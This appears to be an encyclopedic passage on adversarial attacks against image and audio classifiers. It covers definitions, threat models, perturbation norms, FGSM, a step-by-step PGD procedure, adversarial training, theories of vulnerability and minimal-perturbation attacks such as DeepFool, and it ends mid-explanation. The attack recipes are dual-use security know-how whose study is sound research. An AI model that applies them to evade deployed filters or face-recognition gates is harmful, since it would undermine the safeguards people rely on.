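# Adversarial attacks on image and audio classifiers: noise, geometric, sound and physical attacks

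## What an adversarial example is and what the attacker can do

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photo or recording, that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model makes an error, although a person would still give it its original label. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. For example, an attacker adds noise too faint for a viewer to notice to a photo, and the classifier's answer changes to "ostrich". Researchers have built similar inputs for speech recognition systems and for cameras pointed at real objects. They study adversarial examples both for computer security, since filters and face recognition gates depend on classifiers, and to understand how neural networks differ from human perception.

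### Inputs, classifiers and the input gradient

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 150,528 entries. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to put the values between 0 and 1. A sound is also a list of numbers, called samples, which record the air pressure at the microphone thousands of times a second. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, two seconds of sound is a list of 32,000 numbers.

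A classifier is a function from such a list to a label. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer combines its inputs using stored numbers (the model's parameters) and then applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which can serve as probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest score is the model's answer.

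The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture really shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox.

Training moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To find that direction, back-propagation works backwards through the layers and computes how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose slightly. The same calculation can continue back to the input. With the parameters fixed, it yields one number for every pixel value or sound sample. These numbers form the input gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. If the entry for one pixel value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. This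 effect is tiny, but in an image with 150,528 values, an attacker can change all of them at once.

### From spam filters to deep networks

The first adversarial attacks targeted spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past simple linear classifiers by changing the text of the message (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018, *Adversarial Examples*). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field's first twenty years by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), corrects the common mistake of dating the field to 2014.

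Interest grew sharply after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues extended the problem to deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. The search was approximate, but it succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file.

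The same researchers also found that networks with no training images in common can share part of this weakness. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Altered digits built to fool a network trained on the first half caused only 5.9% errors on a network trained on the second. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the errors rose to 43%, while random noise of equal size caused 2.7%. An adversarial example is now said to transfer when it fools a model other than the one the attacker used to build it.

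The networks of 2013 are long obsolete, but adversarial examples remain a problem. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) still describe them as widespread across model architectures and applications in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### The definition and its hard cases

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like. In most of the technical literature, the term refers more narrowly to an input that the model handled correctly before the attacker made a small change to it.

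Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put the difference in symbols. Let f(x) be the model's label for an input x, and let O(x) be the label a person would give, where "none of these" is a permitted answer. In the wide sense, x* is an adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Checking this takes a human judge for every input, so researchers usually substitute two conditions that a computer can check:

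f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a correctly classified original, x* − x is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, or the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The substitution assumes that no change within the budget would change how a person labels the image.

The definition based on a person's label lies between these two. It requires an original input x and a changed input x* that a person labels the same way, O(x*) = O(x). It sets no limit on how visible the change may be, and it admits some awkward cases.

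Random noise does not count as an adversarial example, because nobody chose it to cause an error. It is also much less effective. One of Szegedy and colleagues' small digit networks misclassified every image after adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, but made no errors under random noise of size 0.1. Even noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable left 51% of the answers correct. However, if an attacker tries thousands of random patterns and keeps one that works, that pattern does count, because the attacker searched for the error.

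An attacker can also make an image that shows nothing recognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random images, mutated them repeatedly, and kept the versions that raised a network's confidence in some class. Within 50 rounds they had static-like patterns that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well on photograph classifiers. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had reached 99%. Regular, repeating patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. These "fooling images" are adversarial examples only in the wide sense. They fail the person's-label test because there is no original and a person would answer "none of these". On similar grounds, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness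 of Neural Networks*, exclude hidden voice commands, which are noises that a phone acts on but a listener cannot understand.

A stop sign with conspicuous stickers on it counts as an adversarial example if the classifier misreads it, because anyone can still see that it is a stop sign. A definition that required the change to be imperceptible, or tightly limited the change to each pixel, would exclude it. Gilmer and colleagues object that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with no knowledge of machine learning. That is a good reason to doubt how often attackers would bother with stickers, but it doesn't affect whether the classifier has made an error.

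The last case is a change that alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. A classifier that then outputs "5" is right, but the computer-checkable conditions would count this as a successful attack. They would also miss the error if the classifier still output "3". This can happen at budgets that researchers have used on MNIST. With a limit of 0.4 on the change to each pixel, Tramèr and colleagues edited digits by hand and got human judges to switch their label for 88% of them. Somebody therefore has to check that a budget is small enough to preserve the label a person would give the images in question.

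In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data or the parameters while the model is training, so the finished model is faulty. An adversarial example changes only the input to a trained model, which is why security researchers also call it an evasion attack. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a trigger pattern during training and later gives the model an input that contains it.

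### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Targeted attacks can be much harder. If a classifier has 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from one terrier breed to another, whereas a targeted attack may have to change it from terrier to fire engine. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest.

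Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the input gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or only the final label. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its parameters. Carlini and Wagner defend white-box access as a cautious assumption, even where it sounds unrealistic, as with a commercial product, because an attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the target, attack the surrogate with full access, and rely on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the target.

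The third choice, which changes to allow, is the one that papers most often leave vague. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of rules:

- The altered input must be indistinguishable from an original that the attacker did not choose.
- The change may be visible, but the content must survive. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop or re-film it to get past a copyright filter, provided that viewers can still follow the fight.
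- The attacker may submit anything that would not arouse suspicion, such as a television advertisement that also triggers a voice assistant.
- The input must carry a certain content and is otherwise free, as with spam, which has to deliver its advertisement.
- Anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

Only the first two rules start from a given original, so they most directly fit the definition based on a person's label. Most research on defences has stayed close to the first rule, but in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real-world case that required it. Evidence from practice is consistent with this. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without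 using optimisation.

### Measuring the size of a change

To set a budget, researchers need a number for the size of a perturbation. They nearly always use one of three norms:

- **L0** counts how many pixels change. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.
- **L2** is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change to each value, add the squares, and take the square root.
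- **L-infinity** is the largest change to any single value.

Suppose an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L-infinity size of the change is 8/255, or 0.031. The L2 size is 0.031 times the square root of 150,528, about 12.2. The L0 size is 50,176, every pixel in the image. If the attacker instead paints a white square of 7 by 7 pixels on a black part of the image, the L2 size is almost the same, 12.1, but L0 falls to 49 and L-infinity rises to 1, the maximum, so which change counts as smaller depends on the norm.

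None of these three norms measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, usually counted among inputs that the model first classified correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model correctly classifies 80% of clean images and an untargeted attack succeeds on three quarters of those, the success rate is 75% and the robust accuracy is 20%.

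### Families of attack

Attacks on images and sound fall into four families, according to what the attacker alters. Noise attacks change pixel values, either to cause as much error as possible within a fixed limit on the change or to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. Geometric attacks move pixels by rotating, shifting or warping the picture. Audio attacks alter a waveform, and are constrained by what people can hear instead of what they can see. Physical attacks change an object, the light on it or the sound in a room, and the alteration must still work after a camera or microphone records it.

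Other classifications are in use. Xu, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, complain that surveys lack a common standard. They separate noise, spatial transformations, patches and "semantic" changes to higher-level features. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) includes a class for colour changes, while *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) first divides attacks into digital and physical. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) does the same, then sorts the digital attacks by how they are computed. The families overlap under any of these schemes. For example, a faint noise pattern that an attacker adds to a song and plays through a loudspeaker is a noise attack, an audio attack and a physical attack.

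## Noise within a fixed limit, and why it works

In the simplest kind of noise attack, the attacker fixes a limit ε on the size of the change, usually measured in the L-infinity norm, and looks for the change within that limit that raises the model's loss the most. Szegedy and colleagues had run a search that took a lot of computation for every image, and nobody knew why it kept succeeding. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation that also led to an attack needing much less computation.

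### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a model simpler than any deep network. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for a class is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The argument has five steps:

1. Tiny differences should not matter. An image file with 256 brightness levels discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier would give the same label to two images that differ by less than that in every value.
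2. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η, whatever the image shows.
3. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gains most by moving every value by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.
4. The limit ε applies to each value separately, so it stays the same for larger images, while the effect on the score grows with n.
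5. Neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen to them.

Suppose a colour image has 150,528 values, each with a weight of size 0.01, and an attacker changes each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, each value adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but together they add about 47. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.12, because a sum of n random signs grows with the square root of n. Matching the signs therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does. For comparison, a lead of 5 between two logits already gives the leading class odds of about 150 to 1 over the other.

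The weight of 0.01 is an assumption, and in practice weights tend to be smaller when there are more inputs. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, a common choice at the start of training, the effect of aligned noise grows with √n instead of n. The effect of random noise then stays constant, so the ratio between the two is still √n.

Only the fifth step needs evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The popular ReLU unit, for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

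### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is close to linear around an image x, its loss J after a small change η is roughly

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

where g is the input gradient. This is a weighted sum again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best perturbation within the limit follows from step 3:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, y is the correct label, ∇ₓJ is the input gradient, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. The attacker runs back-propagation once, then adds ε to every pixel value whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε from every value whose gradient is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers it.

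On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method made a softmax classifier (a single layer of weighted sums) mislabel 99.9% of test digits. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled 89.4% and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

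These budgets were fairly large. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, which anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 figure refers to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The noise was closer to invisible in a demonstration on a photograph, where changing each value by about one brightness step changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon".

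The success of such a crude method was evidence for the linear argument, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument in several other ways. As they moved one digit further along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which helps explain why they transfer. When the maxout network and the linear softmax classifier both got an example wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Agreement between the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, was only 54.3%. Under attack, the RBF network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% for its answers on clean digits.

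They also tested two other explanations current in 2014. The first was that each network has its own random quirks. Averaging several networks should then cancel the quirks out, but an average of twelve still got 91.1% of adversarial digits wrong. The second was that classifiers never learn what real data look like. A model that also learns to generate the data should then resist the attack, but the one they tested got 97.5% wrong.

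### Several small steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves as far as the limit allows. The gradient may no longer be accurate that far away. Suppose that changing one pixel value by d raises the loss by d − 10d². The slope at d = 0 is positive, so with a limit of 0.1, FGSM changes the pixel by the full 0.1, which returns the loss to its starting level. An attacker who takes steps of 0.01 and recomputes the slope each time stops at d = 0.05, where the loss is highest. In a real network, the slope for each value also depends on the changes to all the others, so the gradient at the original image can be misleading in many more ways.

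In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied FGSM repeatedly, a procedure they called the basic iterative method. Each step changed every pixel value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. They then clipped any value that was more than ε from the original or outside the valid range, and recomputed the gradient. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For an ε of 16, this gives 20 steps, four more than a value needs to reach the edge of the permitted range. They also used a targeted version that aimed for the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

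"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compares the methods on the Inception v3 classifier, using all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest limit, which let each pixel value change by at most 2 out of 255, but raising the limit to 32 barely lowered accuracy further. Accuracy approached zero only at 128, where people could not recognise the pictures either. At limits below 48, the basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM and left the content of the picture intact. One reason is that FGSM changes almost every value by the full amount allowed, while the iterative method can change some values by less.

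The version that became standard is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and defence. Its update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the permitted region. In full, the attacker proceeds as follows:

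1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each value of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the new point and move each value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: move any value that is more than ε from its original back to the limit, and any value outside the valid range back to black or white.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as a success if any of the runs causes an error.

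Projected gradient descent is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. With an L2 limit of ε, the projection scales any longer perturbation down to length ε. Later variants set the step size automatically, or add momentum so that the adversarial examples transfer better to other models.

The random start is the main difference between PGD and the basic iterative method. It moves the attack away from the original image, where the gradient may be unusually uninformative, and makes restarts worthwhile, since each run can end at a different point. No gradient-based method is sure to find the worst point in the region, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times for each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the region, but the final losses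 were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though their experiments do not rule out isolated, higher peaks that gradient-based methods miss.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the training procedure. In place of the ordinary loss on each training example, Mądry and colleagues minimised the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

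min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training examples (x, y), and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those with an L-infinity size of at most ε. The attacker chooses the perturbation that gives the inner maximum, and the defender chooses the network parameters that minimize it on average. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a step against the gradient computed at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the evidence that the method works for them comes from experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

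Adversarial training is older than PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean digits and fresh FGSM examples, which cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under attack. The linear argument predicts this result, because random noise rarely points in the harmful direction.

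This early success was partly illusory because the early form of adversarial training relied on gradient masking, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019). In gradient masking, the network hides or distorts its input gradient, so attacks that depend on the gradient fail even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large budget had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise only those.

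Training on PGD examples worked much better, as these accuracies of Mądry and colleagues' networks show:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

With ordinary training, the same MNIST design fell to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. Each extra attack step or restart lowers the measured accuracy of the hardened networks a little further, so the figures for those networks are upper limits on their true robust accuracy.

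Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more robust but less accurate on clean images, of which it classified 87.3% correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

Adversarial training is still used, and it still has limits. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common network design, from 0.7% to 61.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Clean accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 87.8%, and at twice the budget robust accuracy was only 14.2%. The attack was targeted, which is harder for the attacker, so the 61.6% is not directly comparable with the 45.8% above. More demanding evaluations use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks.

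### How far linearity goes

The gap between 56.1% and 45.8% in the table shows that the loss is not exactly linear throughout the permitted region. If it were, FGSM would find the worst point in one step and PGD could not improve on it. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed against the input gradient, where a linear approximation predicts a lower loss. At small budgets, however, they often found the loss linear enough for FGSM and PGD to produce similar examples. The linear argument becomes less accurate as the budget grows.

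Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a version of this local picture in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Convolutional networks apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. The networks in the theorem have random weights and choose between two classes according to whether the output is positive or negative. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step flips the answer with a probability of at least 95%. The L2 length of that step does not grow with the number of input values, d. For an image with most values well away from zero, the step is of the order of 1/√d of the image's L2 length. With 150,528 values, that is about 1/388, apart from an unspecified constant factor.

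A simplified version of the proof, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, uses three facts, each true with high probability. First, the output is no larger than a constant a. Second, the gradient at the original input has a length of at least C. Third, within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore shifts the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to cross zero. The third fact is a precise form of the claim that the network is nearly linear close to the input.

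The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, little widening from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but covers smooth variants of it. The most important assumption is that the weights are random. An untrained network's labels are meaningless, and the theorem does not establish whether training reduces or increases the weakness. It does show that a network can have the weakness without having learned anything from data.

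### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The linear argument explains how many tiny changes can add up, but it does little to explain why a trained network gives weight to patterns that look like noise to us. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns help predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

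To test this, Ilyas and colleagues randomly assigned a new target class to each training image in CIFAR-10. They added a small perturbation to each image so that a standard network classified it as the target, then relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations had been the only useful link between images and labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target classes.

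In a second, harder test, Ilyas and colleagues chose each target according to the original class, so that all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The visible content now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet the new network still classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly. The explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar non-robust features. Among five network designs, the original adversarial examples more often fooled those that learned more from the relabelled images.

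This is the strongest experimental evidence for any of the explanations, but Ilyas and colleagues noted that it covers only part of the phenomenon. In a reply, Nakkiran showed how to build adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues later repeated both kinds of experiment. They got 62.0% accuracy with ordinary perturbations and random targets, close to the original result, but only 11.3%, little better than guessing, with perturbations designed not to transfer to other copies of the network.

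Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common this second kind, which they call adversarial bugs, is under a normal PGD attack. They trained four more copies of the target network from different random starting points and measured how much each adversarial example changed the copies' average output. They compared this change with the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful examples changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of that difference. At 3/255 the share was 39.6%, and at 8/255 it was 0.2%. In a separate test on examples built not to transfer, slight random cropping, rotation and colour changes restored the correct label in about 86% of cases. On this evidence, many of the smallest successful perturbations exploit quirks of a single network, while nearly all the larger ones exploit shared features.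 The method assumes that whatever several copies of one design have in common is a feature of the data, but it could also be a shared fault of the design.

It is less clear what the non-robust features are. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless regularities in the dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are, because they argue that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

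*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from the way a network stores features. A layer with n units can represent more than n features if it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on normal inputs, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and their effects on one target feature add up. In the linear argument, small effects add up in the same way, but across input pixels instead of internal features.

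In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made the model easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image network, a ResNet-18, was only indirect. Its internal activity was easier to break down into separate features after adversarial training, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in this network, so the experiment does not establish that superposition causes its errors.

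### Images off the data manifold

Most lists of 150,528 numbers look like static when displayed as images. Realistic photographs occupy a thin region of the space of all such lists, often called the data manifold. A network trains only on points in that region, so its behaviour elsewhere is largely unconstrained. According to the off-manifold account, an adversarial perturbation pushes the image slightly out of the region, to a point where the network's output is arbitrary. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) traces this idea through several earlier papers, whose experiments used synthetic data or small datasets.

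Ordinary adversarial examples seem to leave the manifold, but an input can cause an error without leaving it. Stutz and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained models to generate realistic images from a short list of numbers, then searched over that list instead of over the pixels. The altered images stayed on or near the manifold and still caused errors. Some of the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten character, and may have changed the true label. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) avoids that problem with artificial data that lie exactly on two concentric spheres. The attack still found errors when it took PGD steps and then rescaled each point to its original distance from the centre, which kept the point on its sphere and preserved its true class.

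Many adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural photographs, but this cannot be the whole cause of their success. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. The attacks were only approximately on-manifold because nobody has an exact description of the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) stresses how hard it is to decide whether a given photograph is on the manifold, and notes that defences built on the off-manifold idea have a poor record.

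### High dimension itself

Another explanation for adversarial examples is the number of input values alone. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to the boundary of any large region, a property called concentration of measure. Several theorems based on this property show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier if the images of each class are spread out widely enough.

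Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, checked this condition on three image collections: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten image generators. They drew a box around the images of each class and estimated its volume at several resolutions. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of inputs grew, so the classes are far more compact than the theorems allow. With these estimates, one of the best-known bounds gives a negative guaranteed probability of an adversarial example, so it guarantees nothing for such images.

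Higher resolution made attacks easier. Researchers trained 192 networks, covering four designs and four training or defence methods, on food images and generated images at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell from the lowest resolution to the highest by a factor of about 6 on the food images and more than 20 on the generated ones. On the food images, the typical change per value fell from 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9.

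This result depends on measuring the change per value. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total L2 length of the change on the food images rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2. If the required L2 length had stayed constant, as it does for Daniely and Mehalel's random networks, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39. For the most robust networks, it fell by a smaller factor. The comparison on the generated images is also less controlled, because different designs were the most robust at different resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

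Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate the dimension of the network's classes instead of the data. They consider all inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions this set extends in. For a standard ResNet-50 with 150,528 input values, the estimate was more than 130,000, whereas natural images of a class varied in only about 20 directions. If the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

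That correlation does not show which is the cause. To sample a region, Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and adjusted it until the network classified it with confidence, so a high estimate partly reflects how little the static had to change. The estimate and the attack may therefore measure the same weakness.

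## Finding the smallest change that fools the classifier

FGSM and PGD search for a change that fools the classifier within a budget fixed in advance. Other attacks set no budget and search for the minimal perturbation, the smallest change that makes the classifier err. The sizes of these changes across a test set give robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, at every budget. Suppose a classifier gets all four test images right, and the smallest changes that fool it have sizes 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. A budget of 0.35 allows the first two changes, so robust accuracy is 50%, and a budget of 0.5 also allows the third, which lowers it to 25%.

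These attacks use the geometry of the classifier's decision boundary. Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two highest logits are equal. The minimal perturbation is the shortest path from the image to that surface. These attacks change pixel values without moving the objects in the picture, unlike attacks that rotate or warp it.

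A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, because a better attack might find a smaller change. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks to get this bound.

### The penalised search of 2013

In their search for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen label l, Szegedy and colleagues could not use the label directly, because it stays the same until it suddenly flips and so gives a search no direction to follow. They replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

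c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is low when the network favours the label l. A large c keeps the change small but may leave the label as it was, while a small c flips the label with a larger change than necessary. They therefore solved the problem repeatedly for different values of c. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients, in a version that keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

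The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the answer is only approximate. On a 2015 laptop, the search took more than 50 seconds per image for one network that classifies small photographs.

### DeepFool: projecting onto the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replaced the general-purpose search with a geometric formula. It is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, which computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses a class by the sign of the result. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. A step of length 1 changes f the most, by ‖w‖ (the L2 length of w), if it points along w, at right angles to the boundary. The shortest path to the boundary therefore has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the minimal perturbation is

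r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

For example, if the input is two numbers, a and b, and f = 3a + 4b − 5, then at the point (3, 4), f is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The vector of coefficients, w = (3, 4), has length 5. The smallest change that brings f to zero is −(20/25)·(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and moves the input to (0.6, 0.8).

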